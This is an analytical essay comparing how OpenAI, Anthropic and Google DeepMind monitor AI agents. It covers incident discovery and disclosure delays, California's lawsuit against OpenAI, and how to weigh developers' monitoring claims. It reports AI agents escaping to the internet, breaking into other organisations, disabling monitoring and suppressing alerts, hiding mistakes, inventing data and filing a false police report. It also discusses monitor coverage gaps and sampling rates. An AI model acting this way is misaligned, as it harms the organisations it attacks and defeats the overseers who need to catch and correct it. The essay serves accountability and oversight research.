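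The complaint does not establish that there were 80 attacks of similar seriousness, though that wording could suggest it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the cases come from OpenAI's own reporting and are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company's servers.

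The figure is also weak evidence of how well OpenAI monitors training. California refers to losses of control "during testing", and its main example took place in an evaluation. Some of the other cases may have occurred in training, since the state complains about both training and testing. Readers would need to know how OpenAI discovered each case. If monitors caught the 80 cases within minutes, that would be fairly good evidence for the monitoring, but it would be evidence against it if staff found them months later in old transcripts. The count also excludes any cases that OpenAI missed.

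OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for reporting misalignment, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, such as the intrusions by Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark. But whether OpenAI described its oversight misleadingly, as the suit alleges, depends on what it told the public and what it was doing at the time.

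California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been with the state. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to share information.

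Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

California is suing under two general laws, one against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other against public nuisances, which are harms that affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court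 might count violations differently, but any changes it ordered would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

No court has ruled on any of this. If the case goes ahead, the state could obtain monitoring logs and question staff under oath, which voluntary reviewers cannot do. The court might keep much of that evidence confidential, and if the parties settle early, the public might never see it.

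The case could also affect what developers are willing to publish, because it treats public assurances about oversight as possible grounds for liability, even when they appear outside a safety framework. That should discourage false claims about monitoring, but cautious lawyers might also advise a company to say less about its monitoring, even when the information is accurate.

For now, the legal record covers OpenAI far more fully than its competitors, so the lack of a similar count for Anthropic or Google does not show that their models escaped control less often. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

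### What employees have said

Employees can know whether a monitor was running, who ignored an alert and which warnings managers rejected, but their public statements are usually much more general. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning is evidence of how worried they were about rapidly improving AI, but it does not identify a gap in the monitoring of any training run.

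OpenAI's admission after the Hugging Face attack is more useful evidence. NPR reports that the company conceded it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This suggests that some staff had recognised the value of monitoring that OpenAI was not doing. The admission does not establish who raised the problem or when, and it concerned agents in an evaluation, not a model in training.

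California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the lack of detailed complaints from staff is poor evidence that the monitoring was sound. Even without such pressure, people who know the details may stay silent because they signed confidentiality agreements or worry that describing a weakness would help somebody exploit it.

METR's staff have seen more than one developer's systems. According to CyberScoop, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A prompt telling a model to stay within its limits is not monitoring, because it doesn't show whether the model obeyed. CyberScoop's summary of the testimony does not name the companies that depend on prompts, so it cannot be used to compare developers.

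## How long developers took to adopt monitoring, find problems and report them

Three kinds of delay are easy to confuse. The adoption lag is the time between one developer starting a practice and another starting it. The discovery lag is the time between an incident and the developer finding it. The disclosure lag is the time between the developer finding an incident, or starting a practice, and the public hearing of it. Outsiders usually know only the publication date for certain. A company that announces its monitoring a year after a competitor may have started a year later, or may have started first and not disclosed it until then.

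### When monitoring practices began

In the table, "in use by" marks the latest date a practice could have started. Most of these dates come from announcements of systems that were already running, so the practice may be much older. Meta, xAI and the open-weight developers have no column because the public evidence includes no dates for their own monitoring.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
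|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review of training transcripts | In use by March 10, 2025; disclosed that day | In use by April 2026 (since early 2025, by its own later account); disclosed April 2026 | No statement found |
| Monitoring of internal agents | In use by March 19, 2026; disclosed by that day | In use by October 28, 2025; disclosed that day | In use by June 18, 2026; disclosed that day |
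| Coverage of all frontier RL runs | Rule for runs with tools disclosed August 18, 2026; in use for every run at Astra's level by October 29, and disclosed that day | No equivalent claim, but reviewed all RL environments by August 31, 2026; disclosed that day | No statement found |
| Real-time alerts in training or evaluations | In use by September 20, 2026; procedure disclosed in August | In use by August 31, 2026; disclosed that day | No statement found |
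| Outside tests of the monitoring | July 21 to August 11, 2026; disclosed October 22 | March 2026; disclosed that month | None found by October 30, 2026 |

The widest gap is in the first row, where OpenAI described its monitoring of a frontier training run about 13 months before Anthropic described anything similar. But Anthropic dates its first tools for catching bad habits during RL to Claude Sonnet 3.7, in early 2025, around when OpenAI published. If that is right, most of the 13 months was a delay in publication. The claim is retrospective, though, and those first tools were only a handful of classifiers. The training that Anthropic discarded in February 2026 is firmer evidence that somebody was checking its runs by then, but that was only about two months before Anthropic described its monitoring.

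The adoption lag could be longer or shorter than the gap between the two companies' "in use by" dates, because both may have started earlier. For example, if OpenAI began in September 2024, the lag would be 17 months with an Anthropic start in February 2026, but five months with a start in February 2025.

For internal agents, the order in the first row is reversed, and Anthropic published before OpenAI. Anthropic mentioned automatic review of its staff's coding work 142 days before March 19, 2026, when ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (2026) summarised OpenAI's account. DeepMind followed 91 days after that summary. OpenAI and DeepMind both reported results from systems already in use, so both must have started monitoring before they published.

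The lag in adoption is clearest for outside testing, because the tests have dates. Diario TI reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. METR and Redwood began their test at OpenAI about four months later, and the public summary appeared 72 days after that test ended.

### When incidents happened and when people learned of them

Where only a month is known, the next table gives the shortest and longest intervals that the month allows.

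| Incident | Occurred | Found | Made public | Days to find | Days from finding to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded so that a model could cite it | October 2025 | May 25, 2026, if both reports describe the same case | September 16 | 206–236 | 114 |
| Anthropic: break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | September 9 | 182–242 | 9–39 |
| Anthropic: three intrusions, counted from the earliest | April | July 24 | July 30 | 85–114 | 6 |
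| Google: Gemini intrusions | May | Late July at the latest | September | At most 91 | At least 32 |
| OpenAI: exposed key used and data invented | May 15 | May 25 | September 16 | 10 | 114 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18 | August | Government told September 10 | 44–74 | 10–40, to the government |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 21 | 6–8 | 2 |
| OpenAI: notes telling a model to ignore restrictions | July 18 | August 9 | September 16 | 22 | 38 |
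| Anthropic: false police report | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | 72 | 11 |
| OpenAI: escape to the internet during training | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | By September 25 | Under 1 | At most 5 |

Several of OpenAI's dates come from the six reports it released on September 16. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the reports that day. Mediafax (2026) dates two of the incidents to May 15 and July 18.

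The October row is less certain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that an upload made for a citation took place in October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says that OpenAI discovered a similar upload, of data about lakes, on May 25, 2026. The accounts differ on whether the model already had the answer, so they may describe different cases.

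The pause after the September escape lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, which is consistent with a start on September 20. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) gives the same start date.

Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, says that an Anthropic model sent a false report to police in Philadelphia and that the company noticed 72 days later. Late discovery matters even when the damage seems small. A developer that finds such a message within minutes can warn the police before they act on it, but a correction ten weeks later is of little practical use to them.

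Anthropic published the case with other unplanned actions from its evaluations and internal use, such as exploiting flaws in other companies' software and submitting forms on real websites. By then, it had announced the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. Either that search did not include the record of the police report, or it did and nobody recognised what had happened.

The Medicare portal incident has the least certain dates in the table. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The incident reportedly happened on June 18, and OpenAI found it in August, six to eleven weeks later. OpenAI told the government on September 10, 84 days after the incident. Telling an affected authority is more urgent than telling the public, because the authority can check its own systems, but doing so gives other researchers nothing to examine.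 The last figure in that row is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

### What caused the delays

Some incidents were discovered late even though they were not especially hard to recognise. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

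Light sampling is part of the explanation. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviewed some of its traffic at a rate of only 0.2%, and the cybersecurity incidents fell within that part. A reviewer sampling at that rate reads one transcript in 500. The four incidents that Anthropic eventually found involved seven runs. If each run produced one transcript and the reviewer sampled them independently, the chance of reading at least one of the seven was about 1.4%:

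1 − 0.998⁷ ≈ 0.014

Before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month later, on-call staff decided an evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The table uses July 19 as the discovery date because that is when OpenAI says it detected the suspicious internal activity that led it to discover the breach. Counting from the first warning would make the discovery date much earlier and the response look much slower.

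Even the July 19 date is open to dispute. According to OpenAI's chronology, the company first contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and told it about the likely connection that day. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the loss of control only from Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI's monitoring and investigation had little to do with the six to eight days in the table.

OpenAI published the case of the exposed key 114 days after finding it, and the case of the notes that told a model to ignore its restrictions after 38 days. It took 69 days to publish another case from the same set, discovered on July 9, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, because it often waited to combine several cases or put them in a system card. Such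 waiting causes long delays even when the investigation is short.

OpenAI now aims to publish within about six working days if a case is ready, and within about 12 if it needs a limited technical investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, may take longer. The 114 days come to about 82 working days, ignoring public holidays. Anthropic published the police report nine working days after finding it.

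These figures don't establish that Anthropic generally publishes faster than OpenAI, because most of the Anthropic incidents listed are break-ins at other organisations, which it had to notify anyway, while OpenAI's slowest disclosures concern milder behaviour. OpenAI published the Hugging Face breach, its most serious case, within two days of detecting it. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened.

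Reporting quickly can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the three intrusions 41 days after publishing it, and says the wish to disclose quickly affected both that analysis and the search that missed the January case. Prompt publication was still useful because the affected organisations and other developers could act on the facts before the explanation was settled.

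### Missing incidents and wider searches

An incident can enter the table only after somebody finds it. Two developers might each have ten incidents on the same day, and both might find four of them after five days. The first never finds the other six, while the second searches its old records and finds four more after 200 days.

| | Incidents found | Average days to find | Incidents never found |
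|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 4 of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Second developer | 8 of 10 | 102.5 | 2 |

The second developer found every problem the first did, just as quickly, but its average time to find a problem is about 20 times as long because it also found others that took longer to detect. An outsider who sees only the published cases would wrongly rank the first developer higher.

Anthropic's discovery lag appeared longer after September 9 because the company had examined more of its past. On July 30, a reader could calculate a lag of 85 to 114 days for its earliest known intrusion, which happened in April. Anthropic then announced the January intrusion on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The average lag for the two intrusions is 134 to 178 days.

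One old case can also distort OpenAI's average. Its five cases in the table other than the October upload took an average of 16 to 23 days to find, and including the upload raises that to between 48 and 58 days. Neither figure reliably estimates how long an OpenAI incident normally goes unnoticed, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

Timing also biases the record towards incidents that were found quickly. An incident from September 2026 that takes 200 days to find will not be known until April 2027. By December 2026, the only September incidents anyone could know about were those found within about three months. The 15-minute detection on September 20 is good evidence about that escape, but does not establish that OpenAI's discovery lag has fallen from weeks to minutes.

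Victims cannot be relied on to notice incidents that developers miss. Claude broke into three organisations in the incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic had reached two of them by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the public might never have learned of the incidents.

A developer can also find an incident and decide not to publish it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

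OpenAI officials had known about the wiki but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters' reporting in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. According to Global News, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion involving the software package service RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. OpenAI describes its six September reports as an initial set, so they may not be a complete list of what it had found.

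### What came before each change

OpenAI's early review of training transcripts came from research on reward hacking, and no public incident is known to have prompted it. Most of the dated changes in 2026 followed a failure. In July, OpenAI added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions after a long-running model misbehaved during internal use. In August, it linked its wider training safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems and to alignment research.

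OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted monitoring of their evaluations late, and the incidents that explain why they adopted it also help to date it. OpenAI has said that its misalignment monitors were not running in the evaluations behind the July breach, so it cannot have monitored all its cybersecurity evaluations before then. On August 18, it announced a rule requiring that they all be monitored. Anthropic announced live blocking in its internal evaluations on August 31, after its own intrusions had gone unnoticed for months. The 13 days between the announcements are too few to show that either company was ahead, particularly since neither announcement gives the day the new monitoring started.

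OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face breach directly prompted Anthropic's search, which began two days later. Without the announcement, the April intrusions might have stayed hidden for much longer. This is a strong practical reason to publish early, because other developers may have the same problem in records they have not yet read.

The link is weaker for the companies' new reporting procedures. OpenAI promised a framework after outsiders exposed the wiki episode, and published it 11 days after acknowledging the episode. In between, Anthropic announced that it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour. The order of events suggests that outside pressure made OpenAI act faster, but Anthropic may already have been planning its process, since it was finishing a long investigation of its own incidents.

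Google's delay in disclosing the Gemini intrusions was due at least as much to a decision about publication as to slow discovery. Even if Google learned of them only from Irregular in late July, it said nothing publicly for at least a month.

Voluntary reporting leaves such decisions to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events like the wiki takeover. He thought expanding those laws would be a more durable solution than OpenAI's framework. A legal deadline could shorten the time between discovery and publication, but a developer that seldom reads its transcripts could meet it and still report very little.

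## Testing a claim that one developer is ahead

In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher who worked on monitoring the company's coding agents wrote that, as far as he knew, other labs were "doing worse on monitoring in terms of resourcing, coverage and capability". He gave no figures for the other labs. He was claiming that OpenAI put more resources into monitoring than its competitors did, monitored a larger share of the relevant activity, and had better monitors.

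Other claims favour Anthropic. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's cultural problems "clearly run deeper" than Anthropic's. This compares attitudes and management, not monitors. It is based partly on conversations with staff and partly on events at OpenAI. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, and David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned in protest. But Robinson criticised the whole industry, so his resignation is better evidence of carelessness at OpenAI than of greater care at Anthropic.

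The same post describes a common belief inside Anthropic that the company will manage because it is "better at operational excellence" than its competitors. The wording is thezvi's paraphrase, not a statement by a named employee. The belief implies that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes in running its systems, which would include its monitors.

A company can be ahead of its competitors and still not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Thezvi calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. According to The Indian Express, Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said the industry had not solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

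### Six questions to ask

A reader can test such a claim by asking:

1. Does it concern training, evaluations, internal use or customer use?
2. How much of the activity there does the monitor read, and for which models?
3. How did the developer measure detection, and for what kinds of misbehaviour?
4. What happens after a flag, and how quickly?
5. Who outside the company has checked?
6. Has anyone asked the company's competitors the same questions?

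On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines that recommend live monitoring with a high detection rate and automatic pauses. Readers could easily take these to apply to all settings, but they cover only RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They are also recommendations, so they do not show that OpenAI was already following all of them.

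Developers often use the word "most" to describe how much they monitor. In November, OpenAI said that it monitored its most advanced models in most of the settings where staff or customers used them, and in every internal setting where the models had tools. Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use is on monitored systems, but Diario TI notes that Anthropic publishes no percentages. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and OpenAI counts settings while Anthropic counts high-risk use.

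A developer that uses more computing power for monitoring does not necessarily catch more misbehaviour, because its monitor may be inefficient. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI also have different baselines. Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. OpenAI's August system has a 20% overhead, but that is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, not of everything OpenAI uses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If those models accounted for 40% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take 8% of the total, which is within Anthropic's range.

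Detection rates are just as hard to compare, because OpenAI's 95% is a share of the cases of two coding tricks, while Anthropic's 90% is a share of the kinds of reward hack. To compare them, somebody would have to plant the same examples of misbehaviour in both companies' transcripts and count how many each monitor flagged.

METR came closest to asking competitors the same questions in its study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report. But the study covered agents at work rather than training runs, and METR examined Anthropic's monitoring more closely than the others'.

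A common test can be useful even if models recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what they are being tested for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overestimated how often they would misbehave. Still, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test that gets the rate of misbehaviour wrong may therefore still rank models correctly, though this finding is about models' behaviour and might not apply to monitors.

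### How to rank the evidence

| Evidence, weakest first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The OpenAI researcher's remark about other labs | Gives no figures that anyone could check |
| Statement with numbers | OpenAI's 99.9% coverage of internal coding traffic | The company measured it |
| Published incident | The September escape to the internet | The company chose which case to publish |
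| Outside review | METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI could redact the findings |
| Outside review that the developer could not edit | None found for a training monitor | Reviewers may still depend on the developer for access |

OpenAI's 99.9% figure shows why outside review counts for more than a company's own numbers. The figure may have been correct in March, but METR and Redwood later found a gap in the same monitoring, so readers who still relied on the figure in June may have been misled.

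A published incident is stronger evidence than a company's statistics because other people can sometimes contradict it. An organisation that a model has broken into can check the developer's account against its own logs, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its figures on coding traffic. The researchers who exposed the takeover of the German wiki did not need OpenAI's permission because they could see what the agents had posted, though they could not see whether a monitor at OpenAI had flagged it.

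The ranking is only a rule of thumb. A company that plants hundreds of test cases and publishes its method may provide better evidence than a reviewer who spends two days reading company documents. The quality of the records also matters. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. A reviewer could then trust that the saved transcripts were genuine, but would still need to check that the company had saved all of them.

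### Why counts of published incidents mislead

Suppose two developers each have 1,000 real incidents in a year. Developer A monitors 95% of the relevant activity, detects 80% of the incidents there and publishes half of what it finds. Developer B monitors 30%, detects 50% and publishes a fifth. The number that the public sees is:

published incidents = real incidents × coverage × detection rate × share published

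| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents in monitored activity | 950 | 300 |
| Incidents detected | 760 | 150 |
| Incidents published | 380 | 30 |

A's public record looks over 12 times worse than B's, although their models misbehaved exactly as often and A's monitor found five times as many incidents. A missed 240 incidents, while B missed 850. B's models would have to cause about 12,700 incidents for B to publish 380 under the same policy.

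If journalists and regulators judge companies by these totals, A can most easily improve its reputation by publishing less. It would match B's total of 30 by publishing about 4% of what it finds instead of half, without changing its models or monitors.

ITPro reported that OpenAI warned readers not to treat its six September reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave. They can't show this because OpenAI does not have to publish every case, and the share it publishes is unknown. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then consider what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Another developer could follow a different procedure, because the industry has no common standard for what to disclose.

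Both developers in the example could solve the problem by publishing three numbers: incidents detected, coverage and detection rate. A reader could then divide the incidents detected by the other two:

A: 760 / (0.95 × 0.80) = 1,000

B: 150 / (0.30 × 0.50) = 1,000

The calculation would correctly show that the models are equally prone to misbehave and that B's monitoring is much worse. It assumes that misbehaviour is as common in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity, and that the cases used to measure detection resemble real ones. B's estimate depends more on the first assumption because B leaves 70% of the activity unmonitored.

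An outside tester can run the same tasks on each company's models and count the incidents itself, instead of relying on what the companies publish. Diario TI mentions a British evaluation that linked agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. To rank the two companies, a reader would need to know how many of those actions each company's agents took, and in how many attempts.

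### The developers side by side

The table applies the test to what developers do before a model reaches customers. "Unclear" again means the public evidence does not settle the question.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Says it monitors every RL run at Astra's level or above | Says it reviews every RL environment, but not what share of transcripts | No statement found | Unclear | Mostly unclear |
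| Evaluations | Says it monitors every evaluation at Astra's level or above | Says it blocks escape attempts live in internal evaluations | No statement found | Unclear | Unclear |
| Internal use | Says it monitors all Codex traffic and most other workloads | Says it monitors most high-risk use | Says it monitors agents, but gives no coverage figure | Unclear | Unclear |
| Measured detection | 95% for two coding tricks in 2025; no rate for the current system | About 90% of the kinds of reward hack in one test | Says it measures detection, but publishes no rate | Unclear | Unclear |
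| After a flag | Most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes; paused training for 11 days in September | Human review of internal use can take days; discarded three days of training in February | Sends suspicious cases to people | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside check | METR and Redwood tested an earlier version | METR tested part of the monitoring of internal agents | METR's four-company study only | METR's four-company study only | None found |

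The OpenAI researcher's claim about resources cannot be settled, because the companies' published spending figures use different denominators and cover only a later part of the year.

Whether the researcher's claim about coverage is true depends on the setting. Outsiders cannot judge it for internal coding agents, because OpenAI published a percentage in March and Anthropic did not. The claim is wrong for evaluations. By the companies' own accounts, OpenAI was not running misalignment monitors in its cyber evaluations before the July breach, while Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live and reviewed a sample of the others afterwards. This is a strict reading, since the researcher was probably thinking of coding agents, but he did not limit his claim to them.

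Some evidence supports his claim that OpenAI's monitors were more capable. In March, OpenAI used its strongest model as a monitor, whereas Anthropic's August report describes monitors that were weaker than the models they reviewed. Stronger monitors generally did better in OpenAI's tests. But detection also depends on prompts, access to context and the behaviour of the monitored model, and nobody has published results for both companies on the same cases, so this claim cannot be decided either.

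It is true, more narrowly, that by late October 2026 OpenAI had made the broadest public statement about monitoring RL runs. Anthropic's claim is also broad, but it concerns environments, not the attempts that models make in them. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's largest RL run could help show whether OpenAI's coverage is as complete as the company says.

Evidence about monitoring cannot settle the claim that Anthropic has a better safety culture. Culture affects monitoring because somebody has to take each flag seriously. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags about flawed environments. At OpenAI, about a month after the first warnings, staff decided that an evaluation did not need to be stopped. These episodes don't show how often such mistakes happen at either company.

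For the same reason, Anthropic's supposed operational excellence cannot be ranked against OpenAI's. Nor does a belief in that excellence justify trusting Anthropic's monitoring without outside checks. Anthropic repeatedly found more cases of accidental grading after thinking it had removed almost all of them, and it overlooked break-ins by its own models for months. Even a company with excellent operations might make such mistakes, and it would need outside checks to find the ones it had missed.

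### Credit for openness

Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure can make companies behave better. A developer may want a reputation as "best in class", especially once a competitor has shown publicly that it does more. Each disclosure also leaves a written record that outsiders can compare with the company's later conduct. If readers gave companies no credit for disclosure, a company would have little reason to publish anything unfavourable.

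The case against giving credit is that a polished account of monitoring may be easier to produce than good monitoring. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports can be hard for outsiders to verify and that a company could understate its risks, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a false statement could later be used against the company. This argument is more convincing for specific claims than for vague ones, since a court or regulator would struggle to prove that a company had not monitored "most" of its work.

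Disclosure can also backfire. A company that expects to publish what it finds may examine itself less closely. Once several companies publish, one with weak safeguards can defend them by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

Some disclosures report both a problem and what the developer gave up to address it. After a long-running OpenAI model misbehaved during internal use in 2026, the company withdrew it for further testing. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought this was a good sign for safety, because staff liked the model and losing it slowed their work. Thezvi welcomed the decision but thought it was a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. The withdrawal is better evidence than a description of the monitoring system, because a company that cared only about appearances would have preferred to keep using the model.

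Disclosure should count in a developer's favour when it could help prove the company wrong or harms its interests. Anthropic's admission that its July search had missed a break-in meets that standard, as do the rates OpenAI published for summaries with instructions to hide mistakes. A diagram of four layers of monitoring deserves much less credit, because a company could publish the same diagram whether its monitors caught 90% of misbehaviour or 20%.

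A company that is asked for its detection rate and gives neither a number nor a specific reason for withholding it deserves less trust than one that answers. Otherwise, a company with a poor rate would lose nothing by hiding it. Silence still should not count as proof that a company does no monitoring.

### Secrecy and what developers could publish

Developers give commercial and security reasons for withholding details of their monitoring. Disclosing how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research plans, and describing a classifier could help attackers get past it. New models train on text from the internet, so they may also learn from published details how their developers monitor them.

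A reader raised this last concern about OpenAI's 99.9% figure, suggesting that the danger would be greatest if models knew they were monitored, could pursue long-term strategies and wanted to avoid detection. But the reader acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model would probably assume it was monitored anyway, and so would learn little from the figure. The OpenAI researcher replied with his claim about other labs. He thought that making monitoring an industry-wide norm was more important.

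His answer is persuasive for a figure like 99.9%, because a model that learns that its developer reads nearly everything gains no obvious opportunity to misbehave and may even be deterred. But a low figure for a particular kind of task identifies a place where misbehaviour would probably go unnoticed. Companies with good coverage can therefore publish their numbers more safely than companies with poor coverage, which have a genuine security reason to keep theirs private. Outsiders who hear only that the figure is too sensitive to publish cannot tell whether the company's monitoring is good or bad.

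Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. Publishing details of safeguards can reveal a specific weakness, which seldom happens with alignment practices. Besides public summaries and private reports, they suggest publishing some sensitive information after a delay. They propose a report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly.

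For training, a developer could publish each quarter:

- coverage for all its frontier training runs combined
- detection rates for broad kinds of planted misbehaviour, with the number of test cases
- its typical and slowest response times
- the number of confirmed incidents, and the share of them it has described publicly

A developer could leave out of its report the monitor's prompts and flagging thresholds, the tasks it samples lightly and the examples it missed. Readers could still estimate how many incidents went undetected, but the report would give a model little information about where or how to avoid detection.

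A developer with poor figures could give them to a regulator or an embedded evaluator immediately and publish them once it had fixed the problem. This would need a deadline, because otherwise the developer could keep the figures from the public by never finishing the fix.
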